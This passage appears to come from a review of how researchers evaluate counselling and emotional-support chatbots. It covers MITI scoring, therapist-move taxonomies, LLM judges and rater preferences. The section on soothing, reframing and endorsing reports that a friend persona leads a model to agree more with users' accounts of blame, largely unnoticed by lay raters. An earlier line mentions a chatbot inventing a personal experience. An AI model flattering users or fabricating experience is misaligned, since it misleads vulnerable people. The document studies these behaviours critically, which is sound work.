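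When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three Chinese models on motivational interviewing, BLEU-4 roughly tripled, from about 2 to about 6 out of 100. The reference replies came from the same GPT-4 rewrites as the training data, so the gain would have appeared even if GPT-4's counselling had been poor.

Comparing replies by meaning instead of wording helps less than one might expect. Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, collected 154 good MI sessions from public videos, with 3,706 therapist turns. At each of these turns, GPT-4o mini wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, gave the therapist's and GPT-4o mini's replies an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 means identical. A language model acting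 as judge rated how well GPT-4o mini's reply fitted the context and gave an average of 0.72 out of 1.

The two scores had almost no correlation (−0.01), so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same reply by switching measures. Teferra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't score replies taken from the wrong conversation as a baseline for either measure, so nobody can tell whether 0.72 is high. When they read the pairs with the lowest similarity, they found that the therapist was often clarifying a detail or closing the session while the model went on reflecting. The similarity score alone can't identify this difference in how the two conduct a session, so someone has to read the transcripts.

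### How MITI scores a session

To apply MITI, a coder listens to a random 20-minute stretch of a session, knowing in advance which change the conversation is about, and scores what the counsellor does without comparing it to a reference reply. Moyers and colleagues divide the scores into overall ratings and counts of specific behaviours.

The coder gives four overall ratings from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

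- Cultivating change talk is how actively the counsellor encourages the person's own language in favour of changing.
- Softening sustain talk is how well the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against changing.
- Partnership is how far the counsellor shares power and treats the person as the expert on their own life.
- Empathy is how well the counsellor grasps the person's point of view. Moyers and colleagues separate it from warmth and sympathy, and reserve a 5 for counsellors who understand what the person means but hasn't said.

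The coder also counts ten behaviours: questions, simple reflections, complex reflections, giving information, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy, persuading, persuading with permission, and confronting. The coder gives each code at most once per turn, so a turn with four questions counts as one question. A turn with several reflections counts as one complex reflection if any of them is complex, and otherwise as one simple reflection. If the coder can't tell whether a reflection is simple or complex, it counts as simple.

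Under MITI, remarks such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking" and "Way to go!" get no code, and an affirmation that the counsellor keeps repeating stops counting after two or three times. A chatbot that mostly reassures people would gain very little. Self-disclosure also gets no code unless the counsellor uses it to persuade, so MITI coding won't detect a chatbot that invents a personal experience, such as a divorce.

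From these scores the coder calculates four main results:

$$\text{Technical} = \frac{\text{cultivating change talk} + \text{softening sustain talk}}{2} \qquad \text{Relational} = \frac{\text{partnership} + \text{empathy}}{2}$$

$$\text{Share of complex reflections} = \frac{CR}{SR + CR} \qquad \text{Reflection-to-question ratio} = \frac{SR + CR}{Q}$$

$CR$ and $SR$ are the numbers of complex and simple reflections, and $Q$ is the number of questions. The coder also counts the behaviours that MI favours (seeking collaboration, affirming, emphasising autonomy) and those it discourages (confronting, persuading without permission).

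Moyers and colleagues suggest thresholds for fair and good practice on each of the four results, but none for the totals. They say that the thresholds come from expert opinion and that no data yet showed them to be valid. Passing therefore shows that a counsellor did what MI experts would like to see, but not that this helps clients.

MITI also suits only some conversations. Moyers and colleagues advise against relying on it when the session has no specific behaviour to change, when the counsellor wants to stay neutral, or when the counsellor means only to listen. A chatbot that listens well to someone in mourning would score low on cultivating change talk, but this would not be evidence that it had responded badly.

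### A worked example

Hu and colleagues' best model, built on ChatGLM-4, averaged 17.5 reflections (13.25 simple and 4.25 complex) and 14.20 questions per conversation. Complex reflections made up 24 per cent of all reflections (4.25 / 17.5), and the reflection-to-question ratio was 1.23 (17.5 / 14.20). The table lists the results Hu and colleagues report alongside the thresholds and the scores of 30 sessions by human counsellors from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed MI conversations.

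| Result | Fair | Good | ChatGLM model | Baichuan model | Llama model | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 3 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational | 3.5 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.61 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% | 24% | 31% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

The reported ratio for ChatGLM is 1.25, slightly above the 1.23 obtained by dividing the averages. Hu and colleagues calculated a ratio for each conversation and then averaged the ratios, which weights every conversation equally, whereas dividing the averages gives long conversations more weight. For example, if 8 of 40 reflections are complex in one session and 2 of 4 are complex in another, the average of the two shares is 35 per cent, but the share across both sessions is 10 out of 44, or 23 per cent.

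The percentage of reflections that are complex can be calculated by averaging each session's percentage or by dividing the average counts. The choice hardly matters for the models, whose conversations are much alike, but it matters a good deal for the human sessions, which vary widely in length. The human counsellors averaged 6.13 complex reflections out of 20.30, which is 30 per cent by the second method, compared with 37 per cent by the first. By the second method, the Baichuan model, at 31 per cent, matches the human counsellors, and only the other two models show the shortage of complex reflections that Hu and colleagues stress. Either method is acceptable, but a report should give the counts so that readers can check both.

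The ChatGLM model meets the threshold for good on both overall ratings and for fair on reflections per question, but falls below fair on complex reflections. The human sessions also fall below fair on complex reflections, by either calculation. They were randomly sampled from a collection that includes some demonstrations of poor practice, so matching them is a modest achievement.

The ratios also hide how differently the two kinds of conversation run. The ChatGLM model averaged 17.5 reflections and 14.2 questions in 17.4 exchanges, so it reflected in practically every turn and asked a question in about four turns out of five. The human counsellors reflected in about a third of their turns and asked a question in about a quarter. The model also gave information about twelve times as often per exchange. A person talking to it would get a reflection followed by a question again and again, with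 a fact thrown in every fourth or fifth message, and would probably notice the pattern long before a coder's ratio showed anything odd. (MITI allows one reflection per turn, so 17.5 in 17.4 exchanges also suggests that the raters sometimes counted more than one.)

The overall ratings are the least trustworthy. All ten ChatGLM conversations got exactly 4 on all four dimensions, and every scored conversation from all three models got exactly 4 for cultivating change talk. Ratings of the human sessions had standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.1. The models may be that uniform, but it is at least as likely that the raters gave a 4 whenever they saw fluent MI phrasing. In that case, the ChatGLM model's lead of a few hundredths of a point over human counsellors is not evidence that it counsels better.

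The two raters were graduate students, one in psychology and one in medicine. They studied the manual, attended two online sessions with a certified trainer and coded four practice dialogues. On those dialogues, their overall ratings correlated 0.84 with each other but only about 0.65 with the reference scores, so they shared some habits that the experts didn't. Other projects train their coders for longer. *Increasing Older Adult Involvement in Geriatric Assessment* gave its two student coders 20 hours of training. *Motivational interviewing may facilitate professional interactions with inspectees during environmental inspections* gave its professional coders four weeks, followed by three hours every week. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* had to drop all of its overall ratings, which used an earlier version of MITI, because its raters agreed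 too little.

In Hu and colleagues' test, two of the researchers played clients who wanted to lose weight, sleep better, exercise more, or cut down on spending or phone use. Each model had ten conversations, with the same mix of topics. That is enough to show that the models produce recognisable MI when a cooperative person brings a suitable problem, but not to rank the three models. The test also doesn't show how the models would respond to a client who gives one-word answers, changes the subject or has nothing to change.

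### Ten moves and five psychologists

A support chatbot needs a measure that also works when the user isn't trying to change a habit. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro et al., 2026) presents one that covers therapy more broadly. The team, from the health company Sword Health, worked with clinical psychologists to build a list of ten "moves" from MULTI-60, an inventory of 60 therapist behaviours drawn from eight schools of therapy. The list includes interpretation and challenge, two of the insight skills that the ESConv labels leave out. A turn can have several moves, and turns are labelled by what they do, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge.

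Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the list, each with more than six years of independent practice, labelled 2,620 therapist turns. About a third came from 19 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and related methods, and the rest from sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the therapist. The psychologists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like kappa), averaged 0.63 on the real sessions, 0.60 on sessions in which the model had the moves as tools, and 0.52 on sessions in which it didn't.

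Baldo and colleagues then had three 2026 models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra) act as the therapist in two settings. In one, a model read a real session up to a given point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it led a whole session with a simulated client. A language model labelled all the turns. The table shows how well the psychologists agreed on each move and what percentage of turns contained it, averaged over the three models.

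| Move | Agreement | Clinicians | Models in the clinicians' sessions | The same, with tools | Models leading, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry (asking for information or depth) | 0.71 | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding (reflecting, validating) | 0.65 | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation (suggesting a meaning or cause) | 0.45 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| Challenge (testing a belief or discrepancy) | 0.34 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
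| Support for change (hope, readiness, own reasons) | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Goal setting | 0.58 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Action planning (choosing a next step) | 0.59 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Skill building (teaching or rehearsing a skill) | 0.59 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Psychoeducation (explaining how something works) | 0.58 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Process alignment (checking how the work is going) | 0.33 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

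The psychologists agreed most on questions and reflections, and poorly on challenge, process alignment and support for change. Support for change is the most central of these to MI, since it covers exploring ambivalence and a client's own reasons for changing. Its figures are very unreliable because agreement was 0.19 on only 47 examples. Baldo and colleagues advise caution with all three of the low-agreement moves.

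The clearest finding is that the models ask too many questions, at least compared with these clinicians. Given the same conversation, the models asked questions in 64 per cent of turns and the clinicians in 27 per cent. The models also reflected about a third as often as the clinicians did. In one session, a client says that her marriage has ended and that she feels very down and anxious. The clinician suggests starting with the depression and asks whether that sounds right. Fourteen of the models' sixteen replies at that point only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

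The instructions may account for part of this. Baldo and colleagues told every model to do one thing per turn and to explore specifics, and added that "A single question with no preamble is a valid turn." Clinicians had no such rule and could reflect and ask a question in the same turn. GLM 5.2 also asked far fewer questions than the other two models, which lowers the average across all three.

The models' skill building depended heavily on what came earlier in the session. Inside a clinician's session, they taught or rehearsed skills about as often as the clinician because they continued exercises the clinician had started. When they led the session themselves, they hardly ever started an exercise, and the share of skill building fell from 7.6 per cent to 0.3. This is a serious gap in a service that promises CBT, but it may not be a fault in a chatbot that only offers support, even though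 the comparison with CBT clinicians makes it look like one. The clinicians also spoke, whereas the models typed.

Baldo and colleagues then tried two ways to bring the models closer to the clinicians. One was to list the ten moves and their descriptions in the prompt. The other was to give the model each move as a tool, a function it can call, and require at least one call before every reply. They measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' percentages and the clinicians'.

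| Model | No moves | Moves in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

Listing the moves barely helped, while the tools nearly halved the gap with the clinicians. GPT 5.6 Terra ended close to the clinicians, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only a little. Most of the change came from the models asking fewer questions and reflecting more. Psychoeducation stayed at about 1 per cent of turns inside the clinicians' sessions. The tools may have worked because the model had to commit to a move before writing. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit without tools by making the model name its move first, though Baldo and colleagues didn't test this.

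Matching the overall percentages is easier than choosing the right move at the right moment. To test timing, the researchers sampled four replies for each turn and checked whether any made a move that at least three of the five psychologists had seen in the clinician's turn. At least one reply did in 63 per cent of cases with tools and 55 per cent without them. Even with four attempts allowed, the models' timing improved much less than their overall percentages did.

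Baldo and colleagues describe how models conduct a session but decline to judge whether they do it well. They warn that a model with the same mix of moves as a clinician is not necessarily competent or safe. This restraint is sensible, since experts disagree about the right reply and the clinicians in the sample are only one possible standard. However, it means developers can measure a model's conduct but have no target for it. The tools are still worth adopting to log the model's moves, because a counsellor can compare the move the model chose with what it wrote.

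### Outscoring an addiction psychiatrist

The best published MITI scores for language models are higher than those of human counsellors. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, all available by mid-2025, on two sets of MI conversations about substance use. The first set had 96 written conversations in which an addiction psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines to make them as faithful to MI as she could. The second had 34 real sessions with patients at an addiction unit in Bengaluru. At each turn, the model read the original conversation and wrote one therapist reply, and the client's words stayed the same. The models used a long prompt that the researchers had refined to raise fidelity to MI.

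Eight of the ten models reached at least the fair threshold on all four MITI measures for the written conversations. The researchers then tested the three best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and the open model Gemma 3 27B, on the real sessions, where they had good scores throughout. At least 96 per cent of the models' reflections were complex, against 39 per cent for the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions, and their reflection-to-question ratio was at least 2.8, against 1.2. In a ranking that combined the four measures with a penalty for long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven.

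Part of the gap comes from how MITI counts complex reflections. The psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words long, Gemini's was 27, and the other two models' were about 45. Since a turn counts as complex if any reflection in it is complex, longer turns score higher without being deeper. If each reflection has a 40 per cent chance of being complex, a turn with one reflection is complex 40 per cent of the time, but a turn with three is complex 78 per cent of the time. Jha and colleagues also note that "yeah" can be the most natural and helpful reply but receives no code.

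Fixing the clients' lines in advance also favoured the models. In one session, a man describes learning that the hospital had moved his mother to the palliative ward. The psychiatrist says "Okay", and the man goes on, "That's where everything started." The models reflected his grief at the same point, and some readers will prefer their replies. But his next line was already fixed, so a 45-word reply could not interrupt him, lead him to another subject or make him stop talking. The psychiatrist was responding to a real person, who kept talking after the "Okay".

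Models do worse when they have to hold the whole conversation. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o talked for 45 minutes with actors playing patients and scored 2.5 for technical skill and 2.7 for relational skill, both below fair. They suggest that Oster and colleagues' simpler prompt explains the difference. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest another cause, that a model continuing a clinician's session follows the direction the clinician has set. In Jha and colleagues' test, a psychiatrist had steered the conversation before every reply, so the scores measure how well a model continues good MI, not whether it can conduct MI itself.

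The ranking has two more weaknesses. It leaves out affirming, seeking collaboration and emphasising autonomy, which Jha and colleagues call the spirit of MI, and which the psychiatrist used more than any model did in the written conversations. Also, one of the two people who scored the transcripts was the psychiatrist who had written the human replies in the first set. The researchers hid which therapist was which, but she almost certainly recognised some of her own lines.

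Jha and colleagues also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a person or a model had written the therapist's side of a conversation. The psychiatrists were right 56 per cent of the time, while answering "AI" every time would have scored 67 per cent. But they saw only the written set, in which the human replies were polished prose. If they had compared the models' replies with the seven-word human replies from the live sessions, they could probably have identified the models by length alone.

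### Letting a language model do the scoring

Human coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model, called an LLM judge, to score the transcripts. Judges are good at identifying what kind of response a supporter has given. Baldo and colleagues had their judge label each turn five times and kept the majority answer. On the real sessions, its agreement with the psychologists averaged 0.64, about the same as the psychologists' agreement with one another. The percentages hardly changed when the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times. A judge can also count the questions in ten thousand conversations overnight, which is too many for a team of human coders.

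Judges can also tell clearly good sessions from bad ones. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had a language model play novice, intermediate and expert counsellors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 on nine MI criteria, and its average scores were 1.18 for the novice, 1.75 for the intermediate and 3.57 for the expert. But the researchers had told the novice to be directive and to reflect little, so the differences were exaggerated and easier to detect than those between real trainees.

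The same judge then sorted 133 AnnoMI sessions into high and low quality and was right 91.7 per cent of the time. But a judge that rated every session as high quality would have been right 83 per cent of the time, because 110 of the sessions were. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge rated 5 of the 23 low-quality sessions as high quality, or more than one in five. That error rate matters more than the accuracy when a judge is used to keep bad counselling out of a service.

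Kamaleddin and colleagues also compared the judge with 16 human raters on ten transcripts. The judge agreed closely with the raters' average (0.96, where 1 is perfect), and the raters agreed well among themselves (0.87). Only three of the raters were clinicians with experience of MI. The other 13 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The result therefore shows that the judge scores transcripts much as an attentive member of the public does, but not that it detects what an experienced MI trainer would.

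Judges are less reliable on single replies and on matters of direction. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three people with two years of counselling training rated 96 replies on goal persistence, roughly how well a reply keeps to the aim of change. Their agreement was 0.13, barely above chance, while two automatic judges agreed with each other at 0.73. The judges' higher agreement shows only that they apply the same standard, which may be wrong. The main judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.38 for goal persistence and 0.54 for how well a reply attunes to the person. It did better at choosing the stronger of two replies, matching the human majority in 76 and 71 per cent, respectively, of the pairs on which the humans reached a decision.

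A judge's results also depend on the details of its instructions. Baldo and colleagues' manual for the psychologists gives "What feels most important to you about making this change now?" as an example of support for change, but the instructions for their judge say that a question alone never counts as support for change. The judge would therefore label this very typical MI question as inquiry, which the models supposedly overuse. The judge applied the same rule to the clinicians, so the comparison is roughly fair, but a developer using this judge to build an MI chatbot would see its scores get worse when it asked good evocative questions.

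It still makes sense to have a judge do the counting and people give the overall ratings, at least until the judge has matched two trained coders on transcripts from the same chatbot, including some bad ones. The transcripts should be whole conversations with people, because scores are too high when the chatbot continues someone else's session.

The developer should also test whether the judge can recognise a wrong reflection. They could replace 50 of the chatbot's reflections with ones that are just as fluent but misread the person, such as telling someone who has expressed only guilt, "You're angry with her for leaving." MITI's count of reflections should stay the same, but the judge's empathy rating should fall. If it doesn't, the judge is rating style, and its empathy scores should be left out of both the evaluation and the reward.

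## Whether the skills make replies more helpful or only warmer

A chatbot may use the skills as its developer intended and still help people no more than one that is merely kind. Most researchers have studied this by asking people to compare replies or whole conversations. These comparisons measure perceived empathy well, but they measure help only as far as people can recognise it.

### An early test in live conversation

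In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested whether the strategy labels in ESConv made a chatbot better at support. They fine-tuned two versions of BlenderBot, a small conversational model, on the same conversations. Only one version also learned the labels, so that it chose a strategy before writing each message. People recruited online talked to two chatbots in random order, then said which was more fluent, explored their situation in more depth, comforted them better and made more helpful suggestions, and which they preferred overall.

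Each pair of chatbots went through 100 comparisons. The table shows how often the version with labels won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Question | Against the version without labels | Against random strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 52–35 | 53–35 |
| Exploring the problem | 50–34 | 54–37 |
| Comforting | 54–34 | 47–39 |
| Suggestions | 47–39 | 48–27 |
| Overall | 51–34 | 56–36 |

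Compared with the version without labels, the version with labels had a statistically significant lead at the 5 per cent level only in comforting. Its leads in fluency and overall preference were significant at the looser 10 per cent level, while those in exploring the problem and making suggestions were not significant at either level. This is stronger evidence that the labels made replies warmer than that they made them more helpful. But one more win would have made the lead in exploring the problem significant at the 10 per cent level, since its score was 50 to 34 and a score of 51 to 34 was enough. Only the score for suggestions, 47 to 39, gives little sign of any gain.

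Participants who liked one chatbot better may also have favoured it on all five questions. The version with labels won between 65 and 75 comparisons on every question, including fluency, against BlenderBot without any training on ESConv.

The comparison with random strategies tests whether timing matters. The random version used each strategy as often as it occurs in ESConv, but without regard to the conversation. Its suggestions lost 27 to 48, a split that chance would produce only about 2 per cent of the time, while its comforting lost 39 to 47. Bad timing seems to matter little for sympathy but makes advice noticeably less useful, which is also why Hill puts exploration first.

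This result shows the harm of bad timing more clearly than the benefit of labels. The version without labels was trained on the same conversations, so it could still learn when supporters tend to give advice. Its suggestions nearly matched those of the labelled version.

Liu and colleagues also based their conclusions about the chatbots only on which one people preferred. In the ESConv conversations with human supporters, by contrast, help-seekers rated their distress before and after.

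### A rubric from the same book

A more recent comparison, *ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025), tested Hill's model directly. It ran GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models, each with and without Hill's guidelines in the prompt. All six versions talked to the same 25 simulated help-seekers, which GPT-4o played from descriptions that combined a current problem with a life history and traits such as distrust of therapists.

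Another model, o1-mini, then read two transcripts at a time and chose the better one on nine dimensions, three for each of Hill's stages. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The versions with Hill's guidelines beat those without at all three stages. Their lead was smallest in the action stage. Madani and Srihari attribute this to language models' tendency to give advice even without guidance.

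In one example, a help-seeker is struggling to combine a PhD with family life. An OpenAI model without the guidelines soon offers a numbered list of four tips, including better planning and firmer boundaries. The help-seeker thanks it, agrees that boundaries matter, and then adds, "It's just that sometimes". Beginners in Hill's courses get the same "yes, but" response when they jump to solutions. The model replies with another list. A three-billion-parameter Llama model with the guidelines asks what the person's guilt about the children is like, and later asks about a time when the person felt close to them without guilt.

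The scores can't show that the second conversation helped more, though many readers would prefer it, because the instructions and the scoring share a source. Madani and Srihari had GPT-4o draft the rubric from the chapters of Hill's textbook and then edited it themselves. A chatbot told to explore before advising will do well on a rubric that rewards exploring before advising. The same chatbots would have scored higher even if Hill were wrong about what helps people. The comparison is a good test of whether chatbots follow Hill's recommendations, and it shows that written instructions are enough to make even a very small model follow them more closely.

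Madani and Srihari defend the judge by its agreement with people. Two annotators, whom they describe as PhD-level, compared 100 pairs of conversations, and the judge matched them in 83 to 86 per cent of cases at each stage. These percentages are based on only 27 to 29 cases per stage because the researchers dropped every tie. More importantly, the annotators used the same nine dimensions from Hill as the judge. The judge's agreement with them is evidence that it applies the rubric as an educated person would, but does not show whether a high score means more help.

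Agreement also varied between dimensions. The judge and the annotators chose the same winner in 91 per cent of cases for empathic understanding, but in only 58 per cent for assessing whether the person was ready for insight, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This kind of evaluation will therefore be more reliable for judging warmth than for judging how well a chatbot recognises when to go deeper.

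### Experts and laypeople prefer different replies

One way to avoid this circularity is to ask people who have never studied the counselling model. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*, asked both experts and laypeople about MI. The study had language models write a counsellor's next line in real MI transcripts. The standard prompt contained only the conversation and the task, while the strategy prompt had the model first predict which MI technique the counsellor should use next and then write a line to match.

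Six MI experts rated lines for 100 points in the transcripts and judged that the strategy prompt produced lines that better fitted both the conversation and MI principles. Another 55 people without MI expertise rated lines for appropriateness, coherence and empathy. Their empathy ratings, out of 5, varied by model. The table has one column for each of the two transcript collections.

| Who wrote the line | AnnoMI | BiMISC |
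|---|---|---|
| Human counsellor | 2.92 | 2.87 |
| Vicuna, standard prompt | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| Vicuna, strategy prompt | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4, standard prompt | 3.94 | 3.99 |
| GPT-4, strategy prompt | 3.68 | 3.87 |

Choosing a technique before replying made Vicuna, an open model from 2023, seem more empathetic, but it made the stronger GPT-4 seem less so. Strategies had also made BlenderBot warmer in 2021. These results suggest that counselling techniques make a language model warmer if it lacks warmth, but may make it less warm if it already sounds warm. If so, a developer who starts from a strong general model today needs a reason other than warmth to add the skills.

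In one example from Sun and colleagues, a client who has cut down to about five cigarettes a day says that it is going well. With the standard prompt, the model replies that this is good to hear and tells the client to keep doing what works, whether the aim is to cut down further or stay at this level. With the strategy prompt, it compliments the client on managing so thoughtfully and asks whether there are any changes they would like to make. Experts rated the strategy-prompt reply higher for following MI (5 out of 5, against 3), while laypeople rated the standard-prompt reply higher for empathy (5 against 4).

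Sun and colleagues conclude that people may find strict MI rigid or lacking in feeling. Another explanation is that the standard reply is pleasant because it makes no demands on someone who still smokes, while MI is meant to raise the subject of their smoking. The experts' preference isn't independent evidence of helpfulness either, because they were rating how well each reply followed MI. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure motivation or behaviour, so the study can't show which reply would have led the client to smoke less.

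### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

The reply that congratulates the smoker is kind, but it also accepts the smoker's view that all is well. Endorsement means agreeing with a person's account of causes or blame, which is different from acknowledging their feelings. The woman who concludes that her friends have dropped her because they haven't answered her message could receive three replies, all of them kind. "It hurts to sit there waiting for an answer" soothes her. "One of them drove you to hospital on Sunday, so could there be another reason for the silence?" offers her another way to see it. "They've obviously moved on without you" endorses her account, and she may well find it the most loyal of the three.

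In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured these behaviours separately. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times, once with no persona, once told it was the writer's close friend, and once told it was the writer's licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies on nine behaviours, first noting whether each was present and then rating how strong it was.

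A statistical analysis of 8,930 replies sorted the nine behaviours into three groups:

- Soothing covers validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframing covers offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern and gently questioning the person's moral judgment.
- Endorsing covers agreeing with the person's explanation of events, agreeing with their view of who is to blame, and raising the emotional temperature.

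Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (correlation 0.04), so a reply can be very soothing whether or not it takes the person's side. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68 to 85 per cent, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40 per cent.

The table shows how far each persona moved the replies from the default, in standard deviations. It also shows how well two clinically trained raters agreed on a subset of 60 replies, and the share of behaviours both raters marked as present that laypeople also noticed.

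| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist | Agreement between trained raters | Noticed by laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 | 0.80 | 86% |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 60% |

Both personas made the replies more soothing. The friend also endorsed the writer's view more and reframed it less, while the therapist did the opposite. Most of the difference in endorsement came from agreement about causes and blame, and hardly any came from heated language. The friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events in 13 percentage points more replies than the therapist did. Posts from venting forums received more soothing and endorsement than requests for advice, and the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was wider for them. People who vent to a chatbot playing a friend are therefore the most likely to be told they are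 right.

In a separate study, 94 American adults each read one post with its three replies and looked for the same behaviours. A majority of these lay raters noticed endorsement in only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. They also rated the three personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

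The 60 per cent figure is imprecise. It is based on 30 instances, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent, a range that includes the 67 per cent for reframing. It is therefore unclear whether laypeople are especially likely to miss endorsement or miss anything subtler than comfort. They did tend to see comfort, reporting soothing in 41 per cent of the cases where both trained raters had found none. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, so in many replies its presence is a matter of judgment.

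The similar helpfulness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The friend and therapist personas differed by only about a third of a standard deviation in how much they endorsed. Even if people disliked endorsement, a difference that small would barely have changed the average ratings. A better test would compare the helpfulness ratings of replies that endorsed and replies that didn't, whatever the persona. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's post. A person who has just written that her friends have dropped her might value agreement more than the raters did, or notice it less.

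This study can't show what training on Hill's model or MI does, because Chi and colleagues changed only a short persona instruction. The therapist persona's replies reframed more and endorsed less, which would fit a benefit from professional methods, but the instruction gave the model no skills to follow. ESConv's labels include neither reframing nor challenging, so a chatbot trained on them might learn to soothe as the therapist persona did without learning to reframe. A developer could test this guess by scoring a model's replies before and after such training.

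The study does show that developers can't rely on helpfulness ratings to detect this kind of change. If a new version of a chatbot comforts people as much as the old one but agrees with them more often when they blame others, its helpfulness ratings could stay level or even rise. Chi and colleagues recommend scoring the behaviours separately alongside users' ratings. Their two automatic judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters on all three behaviours, with scores of 0.63 to 0.72.

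They are cautious in their claims about how endorsement affects people. Agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response, and they did not follow anyone to see whether endorsement made distress worse. Their concern that it might is based partly on research into co-rumination, in which friends support each other by going over the same grievance and end up dwelling on it.

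### Models that outscore people without the skills

General-purpose models do well with raters without any training in counselling, as we would expect if raters reward warmth above all. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark built from ESConv, contains 280 points in conversations where a help-seeker needs a reply, and 20 more where a language model has rewritten the help-seeker as hostile. Twelve crowdworkers and clinicians and 16 language models wrote new replies. Raters who didn't know which replies came from models chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathetically. When they compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's 46.8 per cent of the time and the person's 35.8 per cent, with the rest tied.

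The benchmark ranks the best human reply to each moment ninth, behind eight models. ESConv's own replies rank last, well below the newly written human replies. Some of that gap may arise because ESConv's crowdworkers were writing in the middle of a live chat, where a short remark can be enough, whereas the new writers had time to compose a single reply. Still, fine-tuning a current model on ESConv would pull it toward the lowest-ranked replies.

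The order of the models calls for some caution because researchers at Hippocratic AI, a company that makes health-care voice agents, helped build the benchmark, and the company's own model ranks second. This conflict of interest matters less for the broad comparison between models and people, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that raters preferred general-purpose models to the human supporters in ESConv.

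The models' replies were also more alike than people's. When the researchers sorted all the replies into 15 strategies, people spread their choices more evenly than any family of models did. The models repeatedly used reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, much like the strategy preference bias that Kang and colleagues measured. With hostile help-seekers, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring. The leading models lost their advantage over people in these conversations, though 20 conversations are too few to say much about hostility in general.

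Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined what the raters were rewarding. For 101 Reddit posts, they collected replies from three language models and from people with a background in psychology, then labelled phrases by function, such as paraphrasing, validating or advising. Raters gave the models' replies about 4.2 for empathy and the human replies 3.7. Length doesn't explain the difference, because two of the three models wrote much shorter replies than the people did.

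About nine in ten of the models' replies began by paraphrasing the post and validating the feelings in it, sometimes added a word of sympathy or encouragement, and then moved on to advice and information. Only 61 per cent of the human replies fitted that pattern. It looks like Hill's three stages compressed into a single message, without the client's part. The models asked a question in only 1 to 11 per cent of their replies, so they usually went from restating the problem to giving advice without learning anything new.

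Baldo and colleagues found the opposite fault when models held whole conversations: they asked too many questions. This is probably because a model that gets one chance to answer a post tries to give a complete answer, while a model in a conversation can keep the other person talking. Either way, how empathetic a single reply seems is a poor guide to how the model would handle the next ten. A rater who sees one paraphrase followed by one validation has no reason to tire of the pattern, but someone who talks to the chatbot every evening may tire of it.

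The raters in these studies often didn't know that a machine had written the reply. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, but that people felt less heard once they realised a message came from an AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues report the same two effects across the wider research. People who use a support chatbot generally know what it is, so blind ratings probably overstate how understood they will feel.

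### Feeling heard and feeling able to cope

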